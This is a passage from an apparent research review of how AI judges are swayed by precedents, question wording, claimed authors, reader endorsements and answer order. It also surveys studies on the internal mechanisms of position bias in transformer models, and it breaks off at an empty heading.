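Changing the recorded decisions in past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by an average of 41.7 percentage points. But when no decisions were shown, past cases that deserved approval lowered the approval rate by 26.2 points compared with past cases that deserved denial. GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same pattern, with effects of 32.7 and 21.0 points.

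Yao and colleagues had three people judge 40 of the requests using the written policies. The facts of the past cases moved the model's approval by 24.6 points on requests that the people would approve and by 23.3 points on those they would deny. So the facts also pushed the model away from the human answer on requests that deserved approval. If the past cases only made the model stricter about real weaknesses, such as three hours of play when three earlier customers had each played for less than two, the effect should be concentrated in requests that ought to be denied. The model may instead have given too much weight to differences that the policy didn't make decisive, or strong past cases may have raised its standard.

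Precedents should carry more weight when they closely match the new case, and the recorded decisions did. When Yao and colleagues replaced the close copies with copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded decisions fell from 42.7 points to 9.0. The effect of the facts fell only from 29.0 points to 22.3, a drop that could be chance. The small drop alone doesn't show that the effect of the facts is contamination, because most of the substituted cases relied on some of the same rules and could still reveal what the new request lacked.

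However, a recorded decision isn't worth following just because it closely matches the new case. In the game example, DeepSeek followed three approvals that had little or no support in the policy. A careful human judge would have asked whether the records were wrong before granting the refund.

It is less clear whether a model's own earlier decisions have a similar effect. In another test, DeepSeek decided three clear cases before a close one under the same policy. It approved the close request 9.4 percentage points less often after three approvals than after three denials, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 26.8 points less often to 5.4 points more often, so there may have been no effect.

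## Does the wording of a question change the verdict?

Rewording a question often changes an AI judge's verdict. The largest changes are harder to interpret, because the two versions often give the judge slightly different information. When the versions clearly mean the same thing, some models still give contradictory verdicts, while others barely change theirs. Much of the evidence comes from small or older models.

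### Five kinds of framing

| Kind | One version | Another version | Are they equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain or loss | "The settlement returns $600 of the tenant's $1,000 deposit. Should she accept?" | "The settlement costs the tenant $400 of her $1,000 deposit. Should she accept?" | Yes |
| "Acceptable" or "wrong" | "Is it acceptable to keep the deposit?" | "Is it wrong to keep the deposit?" | Yes, if "acceptable" only means "not wrong" |
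| Act or omission | "Should the nurse report the mistake?" | "Should the nurse keep quiet about the mistake?" | Yes, if there is no third option |
| Presupposed answer | "Which area of law is this?" | "This is employment law, right?" | No, the second adds the user's guess |
| Named source | "The plan will cut crime. Do you agree?" | "A police chief wrote that the plan will cut crime. Do you agree?" | No, the source is an extra fact |

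Two versions of a question are equivalent if a reader could work out either from the other using only the facts in the prompt. With a $1,000 deposit, getting $600 back and losing $400 are the same outcome. If one version left out the size of the deposit, its readers couldn't tell whether $600 was most of it or very little.

A judge violates invariance if it gives different verdicts on equivalent versions of a question. A user's guess or a named source can be real evidence, so a judge may be right to give it some weight. The change in verdict is then an error only if it is larger than the added information justifies.

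Since at least 2023, researchers have tested whether models answer differently when a question is worded in terms of gains or losses. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) cites 2023 work by Suri and colleagues in which models' answers varied with this wording, and 2024 work by Echterhoff and colleagues that found the same for questions worded in terms of accepting or rejecting.

Some studies use the word "framing" for pairs that describe different acts. *A moral Turing test* reports that two GPT-3.5 models reproduced a "moral framing effect" seen in people, who are less willing to sacrifice one person to save others if they must push that person onto the tracks themselves. Many moral theories treat pushing someone as a different act from diverting a trolley, so a judge can answer the two cases differently without contradicting itself. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials with nine models on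 protective and harmful versions of ethical dilemmas, and found that the models' preferences between groups of people depended on the dilemma. Deciding whom to protect is also a different act from deciding whom to harm, so these differences need not be contradictions either.

### A vote on survival

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models two descriptions of a vote. The models came from 11 families, including Claude, GPT and Gemini, and every model answered each version 20 times. Both versions asked which option the model would choose if it were a living person.

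| | Instrumental wording | Cooperative wording |
|---|---|---|
| What the prompt states | Every living human must choose A or B. If you choose A, you survive. If you choose B and fewer than half choose B, you die. | If more than half choose A, those who chose B die. If more than half choose B, everyone survives. |
| Chose A | 89.8% | 21.1% |
| Chose B | 4.3% | 68.8% |
| Gave no usable answer | 6.0% | 10.1% |

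Wang and Zhang consider the two versions logically equivalent because each combination of one's own vote and the overall result leads to the same outcome in both. That is true if the reader fills some gaps in the cooperative version, which doesn't explicitly state that choosing A is safe or what happens in an exact tie. It also omits "every living human", so the number of voters is unknown. That number matters because a single vote for B can save others only if it tips the result, which is almost impossible among billions of voters but quite possible among five.

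The cooperative version also makes B look more necessary than it is. It presents everyone's survival as the result of a majority choosing B, but leaves out that everyone would also survive if everyone chose A.

Neither version specifies how other people will vote, but the wording can change how a sensible reader expects them to vote. If all voters see a text that links B with everyone's survival, more of them will probably choose B, and B becomes safer as more people choose it. A reader can therefore answer the two versions differently without being inconsistent. The 64.5-percentage-point shift shows how strongly the text affected the models' choices, but it is only an upper limit on the size of the framing effect. A cleaner pair would specify in both versions who votes, what happens in a tie and that A is always safe.

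The effect of the wording differed by model family. Mistral's three models never chose B under the instrumental wording and always chose it under the cooperative one. The 14 Claude models reversed just as completely when they gave a usable answer, but they gave none in 150 of 560 trials. The three DeepSeek models chose B 25% of the time under the instrumental wording and 35% under the cooperative one, a difference that could be due to chance.

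Reasoning may have reduced the effect. The share choosing B rose from 0.3% to 25.4% in responses with thinking enabled, and from 5.4% to 81.1% in the others. A model that works through the outcomes is more likely to find that A guarantees its own survival. However, Wang and Zhang didn't run the same models in both modes, so differences between the models might explain some of the gap.

### Yes, no and doing nothing

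People tend to judge harm from doing something more severely than equal harm from doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with people on realistic dilemmas. Its first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models included GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, according to an earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*.

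In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. A second study, with 490 people, found the same thing. Every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could change the advice even when the physical act was the same. People showed no such tendency, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

A preference for "no" can look like a preference for inaction, because most people ask whether they should do something and not whether they should refrain. Asking both questions separates the two. Suppose reporting a mistake and keeping quiet are equally defensible, and a model answers as follows:

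| Question | Answers "yes" | Answers "no" | Favors reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Should the nurse report the mistake?" | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| "Should the nurse keep quiet about the mistake?" | 40% | 60% | 60% |

The model seems 20 points too reluctant to act when judged only by the question about reporting. Averaged over both questions, its answers favor reporting 45% of the time and are "no" 65% of the time. Five of the 20 points therefore come from a tendency toward inaction, and the other 15 from a tendency to answer "no".

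The same preference would distort questions about right and wrong, because answering "no" to "Is it acceptable?" condemns an act, while answering "no" to "Is it wrong?" clears it. A model with a strong preference for "no" would therefore seem strict to a developer who asked only the first question and lenient to one who asked only the second.

Such problems can undermine general claims about a model's values. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* used dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment, in which a self-driving car's brakes fail. It concludes that earlier findings about language models' moral judgments "cannot be upheld".

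### Asking for the worse answer

A judge that must choose between two texts and can't declare a tie should rank them the same way whether the question asks for the better or the worse one. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, tested this with Jev, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider. Unlike ordinary chat models, these return a choice, a score and probabilities directly, without writing any text.

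Agrawal and Mamidi had language models compare texts on humor, helpfulness and summary quality, using 1,500 pairs for each. They asked which text was worse, treated the other as the winner, and measured how often the result matched human preferences.

| Change in agreement with people, in percentage points | Jev | Clef Flash | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humor | −1.2 | −2.1 | +0.9 |
| Helpfulness | −1.2 | −15.8 | −1.1 |
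| Summaries | −4.5 | −23.4 | +1.7 |

Only the two large drops for Clef Flash and Jev's 4.5-point drop on summaries are clearly larger than chance would explain. Perplexity Decider's agreement hardly changed on any task, although the new question altered some of its choices.

Clef Flash often seems to have missed the change from "more" to "less". On helpfulness, it named the same text as both more helpful and less helpful in 67.7% of pairs. Its agreement with people fell from 61.9% to 46.1%, and would have fallen to 38.1% if it had ignored the change completely. A preference for one label could also make a judge pick the same text twice, but Clef Flash's preference for the label A on this task was probably too weak to explain most of the contradictions.

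### Nine ways to ask about an insurance claim

American judges often interpret a contract or statute by asking how ordinary English speakers would understand it, and some have started consulting language models. Judge Kevin Newsom asked models about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a case about whether a contractor's insurance covered an in-ground trampoline.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested whether a model's verdict depends on how the question is worded. They asked about each of 138 insurance disputes in nine ways. In some versions, the model had to say whether the policyholder was covered or not covered. In others, it had to agree or disagree with a statement, or choose between two lettered options. The 15 models, all from 2024 or earlier, ranged from GPT-2 to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-4.

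Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute had the same outcome under all nine wordings. Asking the 70-billion-parameter Llama whether it agreed that the person was "not covered" instead of "covered" changed the share of disputes it decided in the policyholder's favor by 46 percentage points.

Some of the inconsistency came from models whose answers hardly depended on the dispute. A model that always answered "yes" or "A" would find for the policyholder under five of the nine wordings and for the insurer under four. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama model split five to four on 129 of the 138 disputes, and it answered "yes" every time when simply asked whether the person was covered.

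GPT-4 was much more consistent than the headline figure suggests. It was unanimous on only five disputes, but at least seven of its nine answers agreed on 125 disputes. One of the nine wordings asked whether it disagreed that the person was not covered, which is hard even for people to follow. With the four wordings that most often produced dissenting answers removed, the models were still unanimous in only 33% of combinations.

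Purushothama and colleagues compared the models with more than 1,300 people who had judged the same disputes. GPT-4 matched the human majority on 83% of disputes when given the plain yes-or-no question and the best cutoff for its probabilities. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority on 61%. But the people answered only one version of the question, so the study can't show whether they would have been steadier than GPT-4 across all nine. Even so, a party to a real dispute could try several wordings and show the court only the answer it liked.

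### Questions that suggest an answer

A user who asks "Is this a consumer law question?" has suggested an answer. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such suggestions in law, medicine, finance and robotics. They tested nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, all from 2025 or earlier, on questions about text. The models had to answer within a few words, so they couldn't reason first.

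In one legal example, a customer wants to bring a small claim against a national chain and asks which office to name. Experts labeled this "courts". The questions named either that label or a wrong one, such as "consumer". Some were negated, such as "This is not a courts question, correct?", and some added a reason drawn from the case.

In the multiple-choice version, the models were right 55% to 62% of the time when the question suggested nothing. Naming the right answer raised this to between 70% and 90%. Naming a wrong one lowered it for seven of the nine models. The effect was much smaller in larger models, as these results without an added reason show:

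| Model | Correct when the question named the right answer | Correct when it named a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 61.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5% | 29.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6% | 47.7% |

The smaller models probably did better with the right answer in the question only because they agreed more readily with whatever it suggested.

Kim and colleagues also report strict accuracy, the share of cases in which a model answered every version correctly. For multiple-choice questions, it ranged from 1.4% to 35.2%, far below the average accuracy of 48% to 60%. For yes-or-no questions, it was zero for all nine models.

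That zero is less informative than it looks. Each case had about 63 yes-or-no versions, so a model that answered 95% of them correctly, with its errors spread at random, would get every version of a case right only 4% of the time. The negated questions are also ambiguous, because "no" in reply to "This is not a courts question, correct?" can mean either "No, it isn't" or "No, that's incorrect". A claim against a shop can also reasonably count as both a courts question and a consumer question.

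Kim and colleagues conclude that the answer named in the question matters much more than a misleading reason, but the evidence for this is weaker than it seems. With a misleading reason, the models answered 67% to 85% of multiple-choice questions correctly, more than with no suggestion. A misleading reason shouldn't help, so these questions may have contained some other clue to the right answer. In the published yes-or-no example, the question with the misleading reason still names "courts".

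Wording had only a small effect in the robotics test. GPT-4.1 mini controlled a simulated household robot and completed 56% of the required steps with a neutral instruction, 55% when the instruction leaned the right way, and 52% when it leaned the wrong way.

Newer models can also be sensitive to wording that doesn't hint at an answer, as GPT-5 was in Jiang and Zhai's questions about people in a line. But renaming the teams in the fake-news debates changed few of GPT-4o's verdicts.

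### Measured bias depends on the question

Wording also affects whether a model seems prejudiced. Lim and colleagues tested eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, all from 2025 or earlier, on three sets of questions about social groups. In one set, BBQ, the questions follow a description of a situation involving people from two groups, without enough information to answer them. The right answer is always "Unknown", so comparing negative and positive questions is fair even if they don't mean the same thing.

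A positive score on BBQ means that a model's answers follow a stereotype, and a negative score means that they go against it. These are the scores for questions about disability:

| Model | Positive or neutral questions | Negative questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −13.3 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 10.6 | 45.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17.1 | 43.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.6 | 4.9 |

The average of Llama's two scores is only 7.4 because strong biases in opposite directions partly cancel out. The gap between the two scores was usually smaller for questions about race, and for Qwen 2.5 14B it was only 0.3 points. Larger models generally had smaller gaps, though not in every category.

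Another set of questions asked for yes-or-no decisions about people, with "yes" as the favorable answer in one version and "no" in the other. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the odds of a favorable decision were about 9% higher for women than for men when "yes" was favorable, but half as high for women as for men when "no" was. A language model wrote the opposite version of each question, so the comparison depends on how well it preserved the meaning.

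The direction of the effect also depended on the task. On BBQ, negative questions generally led to more biased answers. On a set of prompts that invited stereotypes, all eight models gave harmful replies more often when the wording was positive. Lim and colleagues suggest that models are worse at recognizing a stereotype when it sounds like a compliment.

### Who said it, and who liked it

Naming an author can change how a model rates a text. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement, once with no author named and nine times with different claimed authors.

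When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and rater. Naming "a person from China" as the author lowered agreement in all four models, most of all in DeepSeek, a Chinese model. DeepSeek's ratings fell by an average of 6.2 points across all topics and by 24.4 points on the three about international politics, which implies a drop of about 3.6 points on the other 21. On those three topics, Grok 2's ratings fell by 14.2 points, o3-mini's by 2.6, and Mistral's by 4.5, though Mistral's drop could be due to chance.

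One example explains part of DeepSeek's drop. Its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its reasoning was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. This change is hard to defend, because an author's nationality is very weak evidence of whether an argument for independence is sound. On the war in Gaza, however, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements from "a person from China" than with the same statements from no one in particular.

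Popularity is more relevant than nationality. If most readers found one joke funnier, that is good evidence that it is funnier. Agrawal and Mamidi tested whether such endorsements influence judges by writing "80% of previous readers preferred this option" above one text and giving the other 20%, then swapping the figures. They invented the endorsements and instructed the judges in the prompt to evaluate only the texts.

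| Choices that changed when the endorsements were reversed | Jev | Clef Flash | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humor | 22.0% | 10.1% | 40.4% |
| Helpfulness | 18.3% | 9.7% | 27.1% |
| Summaries | 16.2% | 12.5% | 34.2% |
| Highest repeat noise on any task | 3.2% | 3.2% | 0.1% |

Perplexity Decider almost never changed its choice when it was given the same prompt twice, yet it was the most easily swayed by readers. Its choices on humor also matched human preferences 4.6 or 6.0 points less often when one text had an endorsement, depending on which text was endorsed.

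In real use, an endorsement might be genuine, and following it might improve the verdict. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that people's mental shortcuts often serve them well and suggests choosing which to keep by how well they work in the real world. But a judge that follows readers' endorsements even when instructed to ignore them can't give an independent opinion on what those readers liked.

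Judges were usually more likely to choose a text when it was labeled as written by a person and the other as written by an AI. The effect was largest for Clef Flash on summaries, where swapping the labels changed 39.5% of its choices. On helpfulness, Clef Flash showed no clear preference for either label. When judges scored one text at a time, the labels moved scores by at most 1.6% of the scale, while reader endorsements moved them by 3% to 21%.

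### Legal authority

Legal arguments often rely on official texts, so a judge needs to know when to trust them. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it. The models answered with no documents, with the real documents, and with versions containing misleading changes to dates, exceptions or the links between laws.

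| Model | No documents | Real documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

Each question had four options, so guessing would give 25%. GPT-OSS and Gemini scored well below that with the altered documents, which means the changes steered them toward particular wrong answers. The prompt allowed them to disregard material that seemed misleading.

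These results show how much models rely on legal texts, but they don't measure a framing effect, because the law in the prompt changed. They also don't show whether a judge's name or rank adds weight to an argument. To find out, an experimenter would have to attribute the same argument to an appeal judge in one version and a law student in the other.

Molfetta and colleagues argue that models are especially deferential in law, and the comparison with medicine only partly supports this. GPT-OSS 120B held up much better on medical questions, scoring 84.1% without documents and 54.8% with altered ones. But Gemini's score fell from 86.9% to 18.8%, an even larger drop than in law.

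## What inside a language model makes position matter?

Two features of a language model's design allow order to affect its verdict. The causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, and the position encoding marks where each token stands. These features explain why swapping two answers can change the result, but not which answer benefits. Some models with nearly the same design favor opposite slots, and the same model can favor the first slot on one task and the second on another. In open models, switching off a few components removes between a third and just over half of the position bias. Researchers know much less about what causes framing effects.

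### How a model processes two answers

A language model represents each token in its prompt as a long list of numbers and updates these lists in dozens of successive layers. Attention is the only step in a layer that brings in information from other tokens. For each token, the model assigns a weight to every token it may use. The weights add up to 1, and the model updates the token's list with the weighted average of what those tokens contain.

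When a model compares two answers, the causal mask lets it use the first while processing the second, but not the reverse. Suppose the first answer estimates a repair at $500 and the second estimates it at $300. When the model processes "$300", it can draw on "$500", so it can represent the second figure as the lower one. It had no access to the second answer when it processed "$500". Only the tokens after both answers, such as the closing instruction and the verdict, can draw on both in full.

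The position encoding adds information about the distance between tokens. ALiBi, a simple kind, lowers a token's attention weight more the further back the token is. Rotary position embedding (RoPE), which is more common, rotates the vectors used to compute attention weights by an angle that grows with position, so the weight between two tokens depends partly on how far apart they are.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, point out that no other part of the design can carry information about order, because every other step gives the same result wherever an answer appears. They confirmed this by making both features independent of the order of the answers, which made the verdict the same in both orders.

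### Why early tokens gain influence

A three-token prompt shows what the mask does over several layers. If each token gives equal weight to every token it can use, the first uses only itself, the second draws half from the first and half from itself, and the third draws a third from each of the three.

In the second layer, the third token again takes an equal average of all three. The first token still contains only itself, but the second is now half first token, and the third is one third first token. The first token's share of the result is therefore 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 11/18. By the same calculation, the second token's share is 5/18 and the third's is 2/18. After ten layers, the first token's share is 99.8%. Its share grows even though every average is equally weighted, because it reaches the last token both directly and through every token in between.

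Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that, in a network made only of attention layers with a causal mask, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, regardless of the text. The proof assumes that the network's weights stay within fixed limits. It also relies on the usual attention formula, which never gives an earlier token an attention weight of exactly zero, so the first token can always influence every later one.

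Position encodings that weaken with distance have the opposite effect. In the lower half of this table, each extra step back halves the attention weight:

| Source of the last token's content | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, one layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Equal weights, two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Equal weights, three layers | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| Halving with distance, one layer | 14% | 29% | 57% |
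| Halving with distance, two layers | 32% | 35% | 33% |
| Halving with distance, three layers | 48% | 33% | 19% |

With one layer, the decay gives the last token the most influence, but with three layers the first token has the most despite the decay. Wu and colleagues derive a formula for this trade-off. If each step back multiplies the weight by *e*^(−*m*), the most influential token is about *t*/(*e*^*m* − 1) steps before the last one, where *t* is the number of layers after the first. When the weight halves at each step, *e*^*m* is 2, so the peak moves back by one token with each added layer, as in the table. RoPE decays much more gradually than ALiBi, but the same trade-off applies.

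They also trained small networks on a retrieval task. Each network saw eight items, each followed by a label, then a query that matched one of the items, and had to give that item's label. During training, the matching item was equally likely to be in any position, so the data gave the networks no reason to prefer one. Even so, with every type of position encoding, networks were better at finding early items than late ones, and the gap grew as layers were added. Encodings that weaken with distance reduced this preference.

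### Residual connections and the U shape

The proof predicts that a deep model will ignore almost everything after the first token, but real models don't. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) attributes the error to the proof's omission of residual connections. In real models, these connections add each layer's output to what a token already contains instead of replacing it, so some of the last token's own content passes directly to the next layer.

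In the three-token example, suppose that half of each token's content passes straight through each layer and attention supplies the other half. After two layers, the tokens' shares are 23/72, 17/72 and 32/72, so the middle token has the least influence. This U shape disappears with more layers, and after ten the first token's share is about 90%. If attention supplies only a tenth of the content in each layer, the U shape is still present after ten layers, with shares of 30%, 19% and 50%. Because the result depends on attention's contribution, Herasimchyk and colleagues measured it instead of assuming it was half.

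They tested the theory on ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, including models from the Qwen, Falcon and BLOOM families. For 1,000 passages of web text, each 256 tokens long, they measured how strongly the model's prediction of the next word responded to a tiny change in each token. They compared this profile of influence with the one their theory predicted. The error is the average distance that influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other, as a share of the text's length. Over 30 combinations of model and text collection, the error was 0.62 for a theory with attention alone, 0.60 with the half-and-half assumption and 0.09 with the measured contributions. In a 256-token text, an error of 0.62 is about 158 tokens and an error of 0.09 is about 23.

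The researchers also tested the theory by strengthening or weakening attention's contribution in six of the models. In all 24 comparisons, the theory correctly predicted whether influence would move toward the beginning or the end.

This is good evidence about influence, but it doesn't show that a judge will favor the first answer. A judge that draws more on that answer may detect more of its faults as well as its merits. The earliest tokens in a judging prompt are also usually instructions, so much of the extra influence goes to text that stays in place when the answers are swapped.

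### The middle of a long text

The U shape resembles a 2023 finding by Nelson Liu and colleagues that models used information in long prompts best when it was at the beginning or end and worst when it was in the middle. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) describes several later explanations of this "lost in the middle" effect, most of which involve attention that favors the ends of a text regardless of their content. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when Llama 3 70B answered questions from 10 or 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer.

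The two U shapes may not have the same cause. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured influence on the next word, while the older finding concerns correct answers. The researchers leave the connection between the two to future work.

Long prompts don't always produce a U shape. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models chose from large sets of candidates, and their choices shifted toward the front of the list as the sets grew, even though the correct answers were spread evenly.

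Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moved a block of five worked examples around a prompt. Placing the examples early usually gave the best results, but there were large exceptions. On school math problems, moving them from the very start of the prompt to after the question cut the share of improved answers from 42% to 11% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but raised it from 21.5% to 88% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

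The U shape does little to predict which of two answers a judge will favor, because the first is nearer the beginning of the prompt and the second is nearer the end. It would be more useful with three or more answers, where it suggests that the middle ones are at a disadvantage.

### Similar designs, opposite preferences

If the mask determined the verdict, models that share it should favor the same slot. Wang and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen 1.5 on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. These models all have a causal mask and RoPE. Assuming that every verdict named a winner, the first-pick rate is the average of the accuracy with the better answer first and the error rate with it second:

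| Qwen 1.5 model | Correct with the better answer first | Correct with the better answer second | Implied first-pick rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8B | 36.3% | 66.2% | 35% |
| 4B | 29.5% | 76.6% | 26% |
| 7B | 61.4% | 59.6% | 51% |
| 32B | 74.2% | 74.8% | 50% |
| 72B | 79.6% | 69.5% | 55% |
| 110B | 87.2% | 75.7% | 56% |

The two smallest models strongly favored the second answer, and the two largest mildly favored the first. Larger models usually have more layers, so the general trend fits the idea that more layers give early tokens more influence. But models of different sizes also differ in other ways, including how well they understand the task. Llama 3 showed almost no preference at either 8 or 70 billion parameters, with implied rates of choosing the first answer of about 51%.

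GPT-4o mini's preferred slot, like Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, depended on the task. When *BayesJudge* tested it on machine-written summaries, position seemed to affect the verdict in 329 pairs. The model chose the second slot in both orders for 273 of them and the first slot in both orders for 27. In Yagubyan's test on general questions, it favored the first-shown answer on 21 of 29. Unless OpenAI changed the model between the two tests, its mask and position encoding were the same in both, so something in the material or the prompt must have determined which slot it favored. In Mazur's benchmark, different models also favored opposite slots on the same stories.

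Wang and colleagues also tried blocking attention between the two answers, so the model processed the second without access to the first. The final verdict could still draw on both. On pairs that tested reasoning, Llama 3 8B's implied first-pick rate fell from 57% to 38.5%, so it went from favoring the first answer to favoring the second. Qwen 1.5 7B's rate rose from 54% to 58%. Attention between the answers therefore seems to have helped the first answer in Llama and hurt it in Qwen.

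Blocking the attention also made both judges about 8 to 9 percentage points less accurate, which limits this comparison. Their training hadn't prepared them to work without that attention, so some of the change may reflect general disruption. Still, if the lopsided access always favored the same answer, blocking it shouldn't have moved the two models in opposite directions.

### Labels and training

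The label on an answer can also affect the choice. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chujie Zheng and colleagues, which found that models favored certain options in multiple-choice questions, such as the one marked "A". A model can acquire such a preference because one letter follows "The answer is" more often than another in its training text. Claude-v1's verdicts on MT-Bench fit this explanation, because they became much more consistent when researchers renamed the two assistants.

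But labels can't explain every position bias. The models in *Overwhelmed by Choice* kept choosing candidates early in the list even when the researchers reversed the numbering, so that the first candidate had the highest number.

Position can matter even when a judge rates a single answer. A scoring guide usually lists the possible scores with a description of each, which makes the task resemble a multiple-choice question. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that judges favored scores at particular places in this list, with some preferring the first score and others the last. When a prompt asked for ratings on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also changed the ratings.

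Training data might explain why models differ. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained their small networks on sequences in which the matching item was always either first or last. Networks with a position encoding learned to retrieve items well from both ends and less well from the middle. This U shape didn't appear when the training data favored no position, or with the other biased datasets they tried. Networks with a causal mask but no position encoding learned to favor only the first item, even though the last was correct just as often.

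So training data can create a position bias, but only one that the model's design can represent. A judge could learn such a bias if, for example, its training text contained many comparisons that put the stronger option first. The experiment shows that this is possible but does not show that it has happened to any real judge.

Another possible source is preference training, in which developers train a model to produce the kind of answers that people or AI judges prefer. If the preferred answer was more often in the first slot when a model learned to compare answers, the model could learn to favor that slot. But preference training can't be the only cause, because GPT-4-Base, which had no training as an assistant, always chose answer A in Khan and colleagues' debates, whether because of its label or its position.

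There is similar evidence for a different bias, judges' tendency to favor their own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared judges before and after post-training, the later stages that include preference training. Both groups favored their own answers to some extent, and the bias was no stronger after post-training. Position bias might behave differently. Researchers could test this by giving the same pairs, in both orders, to the successive versions of one model that its developer saves during training.

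### Reasoning about the first answer first

A judge that writes out its reasoning usually discusses the answers in the order it received them. Its assessment of the first answer then becomes part of the text it draws on when it assesses the second. If it has written that the first answer is thorough and correct, it may be more likely to find fault with the second. The order could also help the second answer, if the judge identifies faults in the first and then rates the second higher for avoiding them.

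*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared judges with and without written reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning always reduced the mean squared difference between the judgments in the two orders, even when it increased the average difference. Squaring gives more weight to large differences, so the judges without written reasoning had fewer extreme reversals. This is consistent with the idea that writing out reasoning can push a judge toward one answer, but it doesn't show that the order in which the judge discussed the answers was responsible. A more direct test would be to tell the judge to discuss the second answer first and see whether its preference changes.

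*Tampered ML* (2026) provides some evidence that order affects the analysis and not just the final choice. Models had to tell an original piece of machine-learning research from a version with a planted flaw. For many pairs, a model chose correctly in only one of the two orders. To see whether the correct choices were lucky guesses, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 compare the model's explanation with a description of the flaw, which the model had never seen.

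The explanations from the more capable models identified the planted flaw in more than 86% of these cases. Claude Opus 4.6 identified it in 92.0%, even though it had one of the clearest position biases. So these models found a real reason for their choice in one order, but missed it or gave it too little weight in the other. Even when a model was right in both orders, the order changed the length of its reasoning and its stated confidence.

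Written reasoning can't be the original source of position bias, because models that write no reasoning also have it. For example, the models Han and colleagues tested wrote nothing before answering the health questions, and the order of the web pages still changed their answers. Reasoning may increase, reduce or redirect a bias that the model already has.

### What happens when researchers switch parts off

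Attention weights are easy to inspect, but they are poor evidence of which answer a judge favored. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, all the models tended to choose early candidates, but the distribution of their attention varied widely. A model might give a passage a large weight even though the passage has little effect on the verdict.

Interventions, in which researchers change something inside a model while it is running and check whether its verdict changes, provide stronger evidence. The largest such study of judges is *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026), which reports interventions in 41 open models. Each layer of a model contains several parallel attention units, called heads. Mukherjee and Sitaram ranked the heads by their part in position bias. Switching off the highest-ranked heads reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with only about 3% for randomly chosen heads.

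The heads they selected on one benchmark also reduced position bias on others by 51%, so the effect is unlikely to be only a quirk of one dataset. But about half of the bias typically remained, so other parts of the model must contribute too.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also tested a common shortcut that measures how much each component contributes directly to the final output. Its ranking of the components correlated only weakly (0.31) with the results of removing them, because 82% of the biased effect was indirect. A head in a middle layer typically changed the verdict by changing what later layers did, so the shortcut would miss most of its effect.

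Evidence on when the verdict forms also points to the middle of the network. Mukherjee and Sitaram copied internal values from one run into another and found that this could typically reverse the verdict starting 58% of the way through the layers. A standard method for reading the verdict from the model's internal state usually could not detect it until 91%, so the verdict can be largely settled before this method detects it.

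The paper's results support the claims that researchers can read a piece of information from a model's internal state and that changing that state changes the verdict. The paper distinguishes these from the claim that the judge relied on that information when it decided, which the results do not establish. The study took the verdict from the model's next-word probabilities, so the results may not apply to judges that reason at length before deciding.

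Models can also represent position internally in related tasks. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) studied a small Llama model as it wrote multiple-choice questions. Adding a suitable pattern to the model's internal values often moved the correct answer from option A to option B. This shows that a model can use an internal signal for position when writing questions, but not that models use the same signal when judging.

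### Framing effects

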